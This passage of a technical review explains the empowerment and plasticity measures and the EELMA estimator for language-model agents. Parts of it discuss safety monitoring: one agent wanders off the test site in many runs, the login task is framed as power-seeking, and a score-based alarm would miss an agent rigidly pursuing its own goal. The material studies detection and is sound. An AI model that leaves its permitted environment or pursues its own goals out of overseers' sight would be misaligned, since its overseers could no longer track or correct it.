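The second line has a single term because the first action comes before any observation and the last observation comes after every action. The first line is the agent's actual empowerment and the second its plasticity. Three agents with lamps give these values:

| What the agent does | What the lamp does | Empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for both settings | Always follows the switch | 2 bits | 0 bits |
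| Sets "up", then copies the lamp | Goes on and off at random | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Tosses a coin, then copies the lamp | Follows the switch nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |

The coin-tosser determines both readings of the lamp, so its empowerment is as high as two readings allow. But its second setting is equally likely to be up or down whatever the first reading was, so that reading doesn't help predict the setting. An agent that ignores everything it observes can therefore have maximum empowerment and no plasticity.

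Capdepuy used directed information to define closed-loop empowerment, the maximum over all agents that may react to what they see:

E = max over agents of I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ)

Abel and colleagues state that limiting this maximum to agents with fixed action sequences gives Klyubin and colleagues' original measure. This is true for one step, but over longer horizons the two can differ because the original counts only the final observation. For the reliable lamp over two steps, the original measure gives 1 bit and the directed version gives 2.

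### Any stretch of time

Directed information has to start at the beginning of the record and cover the same number of steps on both sides. This is awkward for plasticity, since researchers often want to know whether an agent is losing it. Abel and colleagues therefore define generalised directed information, which runs from any stretch of X's to any stretch of Y's:

I(X from a to b → Y from c to d) = Σ I(Xₐ, …, X_min(b,i); Yᵢ | X₁, …, Xₐ₋₁, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

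The sum runs from the later of a and c up to d. It could measure, for example, how much the X's at steps 3 to 5 influenced the Y's at steps 2 to 20. If all the X's come after the Y's, the sum is 0.

The formula also conditions on everything X did before the stretch began. Suppose a robot's first action starts a programme that fixes both its third action and the fourth observation. Without the conditioning, the formula would attribute the fourth observation to the third action, even though the first action had already determined it.

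In its general definition, plasticity is the largest value of this quantity, measured from observations to actions, over a set of environments. Abel and colleagues mostly use a single environment, so they don't need to maximise.

An agent's measured plasticity can change completely with the stretch of time chosen. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (Hadi, 2026), the organiser's account of a talk by Abel, gives Abel's example of a language model. What the model writes within one conversation depends heavily on what it has read, but its plasticity would be zero over several months in which nobody updates its weights.

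### The mirror, the sum and the limit

Abel and colleagues first show that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. They define an environment in the same way as an agent, except that it assigns probabilities to the next observation instead of the next action, so the proof only has to swap the words "action" and "observation". The influence of observations on actions is therefore both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment.

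This makes the result true by definition, but it also shows that potential empowerment, as a maximum over all agents in one environment, measures how responsive that environment could be to any agent. The single bit that all four controllers shared in the room with the plants was the room's plasticity.

When Alice and Bob play poker, each observes the other's bets, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. Abel and colleagues say that a player with more chips is more empowered, since she can place more different bets, and that her chips also allow her opponent to be more plastic. Strictly, more chips raise only the most empowered she can be. If Bob has decided to fold every hand, Alice has no influence on what she observes, however many chips she has.

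In real poker, an ace on the table could make both players bet high. The ace would be a common cause, like the weather forecast in the umbrella example. The formal model excludes common causes because the agent and environment share nothing except the messages between them.

The second result is a conservation law. The two directions add up to all the information that actions and observations share, which Massey and a co-author proved in 2005 for ordinary directed information. The proof goes through the record one symbol at a time. It counts what the actions so far reveal about each new observation toward the agent's share, and what the observations so far reveal about each new action toward the environment's. By the chain rule of mutual information, these amounts add up to the total for a record of any length. In the third row of the table above, 0.53 and 0.47 add up to the 1 bit that the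 settings and readings share. Abel and colleagues extend the law to arbitrary stretches of the record, where the total is conditional on what came before.

The third result, which they call their main one, follows quickly. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either side, so for a stretch with k actions and l observations,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ the smaller of k × log₂(number of actions) and l × log₂(number of observations)

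If either quantity reaches this limit, the other must be zero. (The formula in Abel and colleagues' preprint counts one step too few in each stretch, so it would limit the coin-tosser to 1 bit, when the coin-tosser actually has 2.) They show that plasticity can reach the limit by constructing an environment that emits random symbols and an agent that repeats each one.

### A corridor of levers

The paper's example is a mouse in a corridor of n + 1 rooms, each with a light and a lever. The lever has no effect in the first room and more in each room after it, until the mouse fully controls the light in the last. Whenever the lever fails, a coin toss determines whether the light is on.

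To put numbers on this, suppose that there are five rooms and that the lever has two positions. The mouse sets it by tossing a coin, looks at the light, and takes a different next action depending on whether the light is on. Counting those two actions and the one observation gives:

| How often the light obeys the lever | Empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One time in four | 0.05 bits | 0.95 bits |
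| Half the time | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Three times in four | 0.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Always | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The sum is 1 bit in every room. The light carries only 1 bit, and the mouse can't learn anything new from whatever part of it the mouse has already determined. The drawback of control becomes clearer if the coin's bias drifts over time. A mouse that stays in the last room never finds out about the drift, because its lever hides the coin.

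The paper describes the lever a little differently. Pulling it switches the light from its present state, and if nobody pulls it, the coin determines the light's state. Taken literally, this gives the last lever the same value as the half-working button in the first section, 0.322 bits, because the mouse can force the light to change but can't force it to stay the same.

These values are the upper limits set by each room, and how close a mouse comes to them depends on its controller. A mouse that ignores the light has no plasticity in any room, and a mouse that always sets the lever to "up" has no actual empowerment, even in the last room.

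An agent far from the limit, with little plasticity or empowerment, can increase either without reducing the other, and an agent near the limit can alternate between periods of learning and periods of control. Hadi reports the psychologist Alison Gopnik's remark that many animals move from high plasticity and low empowerment when young to the reverse as adults, though nobody has yet measured either quantity over an animal's life.

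The conflict also differs from the familiar one between exploring and exploiting. Abel described two small experiments in which agents chose between two slot machines, each with a fixed chance of paying out. The agents kept running estimates of the payouts and usually chose the machine that looked better. When the researchers made the agents choose at random more often, plasticity fell, reaching zero for an agent that always chose at random. When they gave the agents more optimistic starting estimates, empowerment rose, because optimistic agents tried both machines instead of settling on one early. By choosing at random, an agent thus influences what it sees without responding to it. Abel argued that useful exploration requires the agent first to influence what it sees and then to respond to it.

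### An agent if and only if both are above zero?

Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero, but they leave a full analysis for later. The condition excludes a machine that always does the same thing, one that follows a fixed timetable, and the coin-tosser with its lamp, because none of them responds to observations. It also excludes a weather station, which responds to the weather but doesn't affect it.

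The mirror result creates a problem, because if an agent has both plasticity and empowerment above zero, so does its environment, with the two values exchanged. The light fittings in the corridor respond to the mouse and influence what it does next, so they count as an agent whenever the mouse does. This is the right result for two poker players, since both are agents. In general, though, the criterion shows only that two sides influence each other and doesn't identify which one is the agent.

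A thermostat is a harder case because whether it counts as an agent depends on which version of empowerment one uses. Suppose a crude thermostat turns the heater on after a cold reading and off after a warm one. The room is draughty, so nine times in ten the heater produces a warm reading when on and a cold reading when off. Once the thermostat is running, its plasticity is h(0.1) = 0.47 bits per step. Its actual empowerment is 0, as it is for any controller that uses no randomness, so by this measure it isn't an agent.

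If the thermostat's relay wears out and does the opposite of what the reading requires one time in ten, the heater becomes partly unpredictable. Plasticity and actual empowerment are then both h(0.18) − h(0.1) = 0.21 bits per step. The faulty thermostat therefore meets the criterion for agency, and would fail it again once repaired.

Potential empowerment avoids this absurdity. The path from heater to reading has a capacity of 0.53 bits whatever controls the heater, so both thermostats count as agents. But half of the criterion is then again independent of the controller, and any simple feedback rule satisfies the other half in a room with draughts.

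A third difficulty is that every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its actions so far already determine each observation, so the observation adds no information. A robot that explores an unfamiliar maze, turns at every wall and remembers every dead end would have no plasticity, provided the maze never changes and its wheels never slip. It therefore wouldn't count as an agent, although most people would say it was responding to the maze.

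Abel and colleagues admit that this looks puzzling and offer two replies. One is that a deterministic environment couldn't have unfolded in any other way, so the agent has no alternatives to respond to. This is consistent, but it doesn't fit their description of plasticity as a capacity to adapt when someone alters the environment, for example by switching an agent from one video game to another. The definition takes the highest value found in any single environment, without comparing environments, so the robot would have a plasticity of zero across a thousand different fixed mazes even if it took a different route through each. If the experimenter instead drew one of the thousand at random and counted the draw as part of the environment, the value could be as high as log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. As with the hidden cheese in the T-maze, the result depends on whether the analyst treats something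 already settled as random.

The other reply is to measure how much observations influence the agent's internal states instead of its actions. In the paper's example, an agent can remember only five observations. By the seventh step it has forgotten some of what happened, so the environment may look random to it even if it isn't.

This works for a robot that wanders at random while it draws a map, since its observations shape the map. It isn't enough for a deterministic planner in a deterministic maze, where every action, observation and memory state has a probability of 1. All the entropies are then 0, and so is every version of plasticity. To get a higher value, one would have to replace the true probabilities with the planner's own and measure how uncertain it is about the maze. Mistaken beliefs could distort this subjective plasticity, as they distort subjective empowerment.

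Measuring internal influence does help with the thermostat if we measure how observations influence the agent's policy. The thermostat's actions respond to the temperature, but its policy never changes, so observations have no influence on it. Abel and colleagues say their results carry over to this version of the measure with little change. But, as with Kagan and colleagues' classes, the analyst has to decide what counts as the policy.

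Even a system that passes may not be autonomous in the ordinary sense. Suppose a robot has two possible actions, and its observations include signals from an operator's joystick. If the operator is unpredictable and the robot always obeys, the robot has 1 bit of plasticity per step, the maximum for two actions. By the mirror result, that bit is also the environment's empowerment over the robot, which in this case comes from the operator. High plasticity therefore can't distinguish between an agent that learns readily from the world and one that does whatever it is told.

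According to Hadi, Abel called the two measures only pieces of the picture and agreed that goals, intentions and internal models are missing. Abel suggested that one could treat reward as a special kind of observation and measure how sensitive the agent is to it, but he thought this would still not show whether the agent's influence served any goal.

### An equation for the highest plasticity

Until recently, researchers had methods for finding behaviour that maximises empowerment but none for plasticity. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, supply one for worlds in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can see the state. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as an immediate gain plus the value of the situation that follows. Theirs is

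V(s, a) = max over π of E[ log₂ ( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γ V(s′, a′) ]

Here s and a are the current state and action, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the agent's response to it. The policy π gives the probability of a′ after the agent has seen s′, and q gives the probability of a′ before the agent has seen it. The average of the logarithm is the mutual information between the new state and the response, so an agent gains by responding differently to different new states it could not predict. The factor γ, 0.9 in the experiments, gives later gains less weight.

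One can solve the equation by starting with any guess at V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Lucas and Precup prove that each round shrinks the largest gap between two guesses to at most 0.9 times its previous size, because the information terms cancel in the comparison. Every starting guess therefore leads to the same answer, and less than 0.003 per cent of the original error remains after 100 rounds.

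The maximum is hard to compute because q depends on the agent's responses to all the possible next states, so the agent has to choose them together. With four actions and ten equally likely next states, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to choose them. But the information term depends only on the total probability that each action receives, and there are just 286 different sets of totals. The algorithm therefore assigns actions one state at a time and keeps only the best assignment for each set of totals.

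Lucas and Precup also prove that the best policy never needs to be random. Their proof wrongly treats q as fixed while the policy varies, but the conclusion holds because mutual information is a convex function of the policy. An agent without randomness has no actual empowerment, so an agent that maximises plasticity this way can end up with no empowerment even when the limit on their sum would allow some.

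This happened in their smallest test world, which has two states and two actions. In state 1 the action determines the next state, and in state 0 it has no effect. The best policy always leaves state 1 at once, because nothing unpredictable can happen there. Lucas and Precup report about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The plasticity figure may be too high. If state 0 leads to each state half the time, 0.92 bits is the entropy of the agent's actions, but the directed information is 0.67 bits per step, since the state after state 1 is always certain. They note a discrepancy between their equation and the directed-information definition, because policies with the same value can differ in total plasticity.

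The equation measures the most responsive behaviour that a given world allows. To measure an existing agent, one would instead calculate the directed information under that agent's own policy. Like potential empowerment, the value depends on where the agent is. In a second test, an agent steered along a five-lane road in gusts of wind. Away from the edges, the wind could put the agent in any of three lanes with equal probability, and the agent could respond to each with a different move, giving a value of 1.585 bits. The value was lowest when the agent steered off the road, where the edge leaves the wind less room to vary the result.

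In the last test, the agent could cross a bridge into either of two rooms. In one, it could move freely. In the other, every action sent it to a random cell. The plasticity-maximising agent chose the second room, where it could respond differently to each new position, although its choice of action had no effect on where it went next.

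## Language-model agents in games, on websites and with tools

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a text description of its situation, carries out the model's reply as an action, and repeats. The reply may be "Move Left" in a game, a click on a link or a query to an airline's booking system. The agent observes pages of text, and nobody can list every page it might see. Two pages may describe the same situation in different words.

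*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced EELMA, a method that estimates effective empowerment from recordings of language-model agents at work. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper in 2026. Researchers usually test these agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known solutions. Benchmarks are expensive to build, and they can miss an agent's improvement at something their designers didn't think of. Song and colleagues wanted a measure of capability that doesn't need a list of goals.

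### One action and a later state

The calculation looks at one action at a time. The agent is in state s and takes action a. The analyst then picks a later moment at random and notes the state s* at that moment, with near moments more likely than distant ones. In their calculation of the maximum for the Tower of Hanoi, each further step is 0.9 times as likely as the one before, so the later moment is about ten steps ahead on average. The mutual information between the action and the later state is

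I(A; S* | s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s* | s, a) log₂ [ p(s* | s, a) / p(s* | s) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent really takes action a in state s. Effective empowerment is the average of this quantity over the states that the agent visits.

The formula resembles the one for capacity, but it uses the agent's own action probabilities instead of the best possible ones. Only the current action counts as the input, and the agent's policy chooses all later actions.

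This mutual information is also the difference between two entropies. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar quantity, on-policy empowerment, in that form. The first entropy, H(S* | s), is the spread of states the agent might reach from s, and the second, H(S* | A, s), is the spread that remains once the action is known. An agent scores well if it reaches many different states and its current action is a good predictor of which one it reaches.

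An agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores 0 in that state, as the ideal cheese-seeker did in the T-maze. A language-model agent that had found the best action in every state and always took it would also score 0.

### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation in these recordings probably comes from the goals the researchers gave the agents. Song and colleagues chose a random goal for each game, and on the websites they added goals written by language models. In the grid world, the goal is in the agent's instructions, while the state lists only the positions of the agent and the boxes. The same agent in the same cell may therefore go left in one run and right in another. Language models also usually generate words partly at random, which can add variation.

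For example, an agent might start in a long corridor with one door five cells to its left and another five cells to its right. The researcher names one of the doors at random, and the agent walks to it and stays there. An observer who sees the first step can predict where the agent will be ten steps later, so the step and the later position share 1 bit. Another agent ignores its instructions and tosses a coin at every step. Its first step shares only 0.08 bits with its position ten steps later, because the nine random steps that follow also affect where it ends up.

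Steadily pursuing varied goals therefore raises an agent's score, which is a good reason to expect the score to correlate with success at tasks. But this increase depends on leaving the goal out of the state. If the analyst counted the researcher's instruction as part of the state, the obedient agent's first step would be certain, so it would score 0 and rank below the coin-tosser, which would keep its 0.08 bits. This matters for the web tasks, where the record of each step contains both the objective and the page.

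The obedient agent's first step also doesn't affect where it ends up. If someone pushed it one cell the wrong way, it would turn round and still be at its door ten steps later. The step and the final position share 1 bit of information because both depend on the researcher's instruction. Only interventions could rule out such a common cause, but EELMA uses recordings in which nobody intervened.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using effective empowerment as a proxy for reward, which they adapt from earlier work by Vivek Myers and others. They assume that goals are spread evenly over the possible states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it prefers actions with higher reward but sometimes errs. A coefficient β describes how strongly it prefers them. If the agent looks far enough ahead, then

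√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

where e is about 2.718 and the reward includes a small bonus for acting unpredictably.

The proof assumes that an agent's current actions don't affect the state of the world far in the future, and that the two are related only because both reflect the same goal. Under this assumption, the information they share comes from the goal, as it does in the corridor. The theorem therefore supports using the score to measure how well an agent carries out goals it receives, but gives less support to Song and colleagues' description of the score as the influence of the agent's actions.

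The inequality also can't rank agents by itself. If one agent's β is twice as large as another's, the same empowerment guarantees it only half as much reward. An agent may also earn far more than the guaranteed minimum.

### Two scores and their difference

EELMA estimates the logarithm in the formula without counting states. It works as follows:

1. From each recording, take a state, the action the agent took there and a randomly chosen later state.
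2. Turn each text into a list of numbers with a ready-made text-embedding model, and shorten the list to 32 numbers with a small neural network.
3. Compute two scores for how well the later state fits. One uses only the starting state, and the other uses the starting state and the action.
4. Train the networks to give the true later state a higher score than later states from other recordings. The training uses 256 examples at a time.
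5. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the differences.

Researchers call this contrastive learning, because the networks learn by contrasting a true match with false ones. If training succeeds, the scores approach

score with action = log p(s* | s, a) − log p(s*) − log C₁

score without action = log p(s* | s) − log p(s*) − log C₂

The term log p(s*) cancels in the subtraction, leaving the logarithm from the formula. The constants C₁ and C₂, which come from the training method, may not cancel completely, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that this can leave a bias.

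The decoder bound used for reinforcement-learning agents could only underestimate the true value, but the difference between two underestimates can be too low or too high. Suppose the current page shares 5 bits of information with the later page, and the current page and the action together share 5.4 bits with it, so the true difference is 0.4 bits. Estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 bits would give a difference of 0.2 bits, while estimates of 4.7 and 5.3 bits would give 0.6.

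The choice of embedding model also affects the error. In a grid world with reworded descriptions, Song and colleagues tried three embedding models and found typical errors of 0.03 to 0.05 bits. When they kept one of these models fixed during training, its error was 0.11 bits. The average effective empowerment in their grid world was only about 0.13 bits, so such errors could easily change which of two similar agents ranks higher.

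### Boxes and disks

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in games small enough that they could check its estimates by counting how often each action led to each later state. In one, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini had to reach a random cell in a five-by-five grid. In another, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes between three rods, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks there are 3⁴ = 81 legal arrangements.

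EELMA ranked the states much as counting did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. In the grid world, effective empowerment was lowest when boxes the agent couldn't move shut it in, higher when there was a way out, and highest when the agent could move the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the values were higher when the disks were spread out than when they were all on one rod. The player has three legal moves when the disks are on two or three rods, but only two from a single stack, where only the smallest disk can move.

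Legal moves also scored higher than illegal ones, which leave the game unchanged. These comparisons confirm that the method can find places and actions that offer more options, as earlier methods did in simpler mazes.

The advantage over counting should appear when the same state can have many descriptions. To test this, Song and colleagues had a small language model reword the states. The average values, in bits, were:

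| Method | Grid world | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, original descriptions | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, original descriptions | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Counting, reworded descriptions | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, reworded descriptions | 0.155 | 0.025 |

Counting fails because it treats every new sentence as a new state, and a state that appears once, with one action, contributes 0 bits. EELMA still worked with the new wording in the grid world, but in the Tower of Hanoi its estimate fell to about a tenth of its previous value. Some of the rewording was poor. One description of a full rod called its disks "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

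Song and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate the empowerment of states directly. Its answers were 10 to 25 times too high. This was a poor test because they told the model to give a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a number of bits, and gave it a definition of potential empowerment instead of effective empowerment.

### The same game with less thinking

The games also allowed a comparison that most of the earlier experiments lacked, because the researchers changed the controller and left the game alone. Normally they told the agent to reason step by step before each move. When they removed this instruction, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. (The paper gives falls of 99 and 65 per cent, but the rounded values give about 95 and 69.)

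The legal moves and their results were the same with and without reasoning, so the agent's potential empowerment over the game was too. The score must have fallen because of how the agent chose its moves. Reward also fell, which suggests that the agent was playing badly. The score alone wouldn't show this, since it also falls towards 0 for an agent that plays perfectly but always has the same goal.

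When Song and colleagues gave the agent a memory of its previous three replies instead of none, its effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger models also scored higher in the Qwen2.5 family, tested from 3 to 72 billion parameters, but the Gemma and Llama families showed no such pattern. Across these changes to the agent, effective empowerment correlated strongly with reward.

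By contrast, when the researchers made the games harder by adding boxes to the grid or disks to the tower, the agents' rewards fell, and their effective empowerment fell further below the maximum calculated with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. More objects make more arrangements possible, but an agent that loses track of the objects can't make use of those extra options.

### Four websites

WebArena is a benchmark of working copies of websites on which an agent can click, type, scroll and open pages. Song and colleagues used four of its domains: a copy of the forum Reddit, a copy of GitLab (where programmers share code), an online shop called Shopping, and Shopping Admin, the part of a shop that only its managers see. A typical task is to find the price range of a certain kind of photo printer.

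Discounted reward gives less credit for a success that took more steps. Its correlation with empowerment was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of the domains, but in Shopping there was no clear relationship.

These correlations rest on very little data. One can reproduce them from the published averages for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, so each correlation has three points. Three pairs of unrelated random numbers would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.94, positive or negative, about 22 per cent of the time. The same averages also give the correlation with the plain success rate, which the discount doesn't affect:

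| Domain | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shopping | −0.11 | −0.99 |

On Reddit, o3 completed 17 per cent of its tasks and GPT-4o completed 14 per cent. But o3's successful runs took about 20 steps on average, compared with 14 for GPT-4o, and its effective empowerment was lower, at 0.39 bits compared with 0.71. The formula gives most weight to the near future, so an agent that takes longer to succeed can score lower even if it succeeds more often. Effective empowerment may reflect speed here at least as much as success.

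Song and colleagues suggest that the hard part of Shopping is reasoning about prices. An agent may find every relevant page and still work out the wrong range. The run ends when the agent announces an answer, so whether the answer is right doesn't affect which pages it reaches. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment of the three models in this domain and the lowest success rate.

The website also affects the score, as the maze did for simpler agents. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50 bits on Shopping, while the stronger GPT-4o scored 0.46 on Shopping Admin, so a ranking that mixed websites could put the weaker model first.

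### Wandering off and calling the wrong tool

A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored high on the Reddit tasks because it often left the copy of Reddit for outside websites, which had little to do with ability. It did this in 43 of its 106 runs, or about 40 per cent. More than half of these visits were to the real Reddit, and others were to blank pages or Reddit's help pages. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking, but they attribute it to confusion between the copy and the original.

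A click that takes the agent to a different website changes what it will see for many steps, so the formula gives the click a high value whether or not the new pages are useful. That value may be right as a measure of influence over observations, and is misleading only as a measure of ability. It could also help someone who monitors agents, by prompting them to check the recordings and find that the agent had left the test site.

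A similar problem appeared in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and uses software tools, for example to change a booking. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. On airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, it fell with size. All the models did badly on the retail tasks, and the smaller ones made a greater variety of invalid tool calls.

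An invalid call doesn't change the customer's order, but it may produce an error message that the agent observes. If an agent makes four different invalid calls equally often, and each produces its own error message, its calls share 2 bits of information with the next observation. The figure is 0 bits for an agent that always makes the one correct call. An illegal move in the grid world had no such effect because the state listed only positions.

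One might think that any measure of variety would do as well as empowerment. Song and colleagues checked this by pooling the domains of each benchmark and calculating rank correlations with discounted reward for several simpler measures:

| Measure | WebArena | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment (EELMA) | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Spread of states visited, with later states discounted | 0.16 | −0.71 |
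| Spread of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of states in a run that are new | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Empowerment did best on both benchmarks, as one would expect, because a measure of spread includes only the first of empowerment's two entropies. An agent that moves at random visits many states, but its current action is a poor guide to where it will be later.

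Even so, 0.39 is much weaker than the correlations within three of the WebArena domains. It comes from 16 pairs of model and domain, and even if one treats the pairs as independent, the approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.74. The 0.71 correlation comes from only six pairs, and Song and colleagues treat it as descriptive. The order of the models was reversed in retail, so much of the positive correlation probably comes from differences between the two domains.

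### Typing the right password

To study the moment when an agent gains access to something, Song and colleagues also changed Shopping Admin so that the agent started logged out and had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it had a memory of its previous step, but failed in all 20 runs without one. GPT-4o-mini had the same memory and failed in all 182 runs.

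They then compared the estimates for single typing actions:

| What the agent typed | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits | 0.170 bits |
| Password | 0.210 bits | −0.152 bits |
| Both together | 0.365 bits | −0.127 bits |

Valid entries scored clearly higher overall. The difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries. Song and colleagues conclude that empowerment could help detect an agent taking control of an administrator's account, without anyone having to list such events in advance.

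The negative values are errors, because neither the true mutual information nor the true average for a particular action can be negative. The estimate for invalid passwords is therefore at least 0.152 bits too low, an error nearly as large as the value for valid passwords.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that gaining access scores higher than losing it. It measures how much a particular action changes the expected future, for better or worse. Suppose an agent types the right password nine times in ten and stays logged in, but otherwise types a wrong one and is locked out for good. The right password scores log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits, while the wrong one scores log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, because being locked out is less expected. An alarm triggered by high scores would therefore flag the lockout rather than the successful login.

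In the experiment, an agent that typed a wrong password could presumably try again, so the mistake changed its future much less. Comparing the empowerment of the agent's state before and after the login might be a more reliable way to detect new access, because the manager's pages offer many more different things to do than the login page.

Song and colleagues present the login as a case study in power-seeking, although they say that high empowerment doesn't make an agent power-seeking. But this agent needed the login details for its task, and the standard instructions for the web tasks include directions for finding them. An agent that stole a manager's password could produce the same rise in empowerment as one that used a password its employer had given it.

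### A capable agent and an autonomous one

The study's main comparisons are all between empowerment and capability, as measured by reward. They give some support to the idea that an agent with higher effective empowerment is better at a range of tasks, at least when its actions are mostly valid and it stays on the site. None of them tests whether such an agent is more autonomous. The researchers, or language models working for them, chose every goal, and no experiment varied how independently an agent worked.

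*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* defines agency as independent of measures of intelligence and gives it three dimensions: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. It proposes to measure and control these dimensions through a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside it.

Goal persistence can raise effective empowerment, as it did for the agent that walked steadily to its door. Independent operation need not affect it, because if a person dictated every click and made the same choices the agent would have made, the recordings would contain the same pages and actions.

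Effective empowerment can fall when an agent's preferences become rigid. Suppose an agent stops following the researchers' varied goals and consistently pursues one goal of its own in every run. It will then take the same action whenever it is in the same state, and its effective empowerment will fall to 0, even though it has become more autonomous in the ordinary sense. An overseer who watched only for high scores would miss such an agent.

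### Older models and later work

The models in the web and tool experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and some in the games are older. GPT-4o-mini's failure to log in is therefore weak evidence about how newer agents would perform. More capable models may make fewer invalid calls, which would remove one source of misleading scores. They may also act more consistently, which could lower their effective empowerment even as their success rate rises.

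No later study appears to have repeated the measurements on newer language models. In October 2026, Garg and colleagues described EELMA as the closest method to their own and adapted it for simulated robots. In their tests, the adapted version gave reasonable but noisy estimates that captured only broad trends. They also pointed out that such estimators measure what the current policy does, which may be far below the most an agent could achieve.

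*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment instead, but its agents learn by reinforcement learning and don't use language models. In Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, agents that sought high potential empowerment learned to make tools and to build shelters at night.

For Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only the contents of the agent's inventory as outcomes. Otherwise an agent could have gained empowerment by learning to control its own hunger or health, including how to make its health worse. A similar restriction might help with language-model agents. If only changes to a customer's order counted, for example, an agent would not gain empowerment by producing a variety of error messages. But someone would have to choose what counts for each task, and one reason for using empowerment was to avoid such choices.

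Two papers from 2026 use empowerment for other purposes. *Learning to Choose* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which each passes its output to the next. It uses empowerment to guide the choice of method, and treats a low value as a sign that an early choice is being lost through misunderstandings or errors later in the chain. MacDonald (2026), in *Epistemic Empowerment and Belief Curvature in LLM Agents*, proposes a measure of empowerment over a model's beliefs instead of its surroundings. The measure is meant to capture traits such as a tendency to fix on a single hypothesis, or an ability to take actions that test the model's own beliefs.
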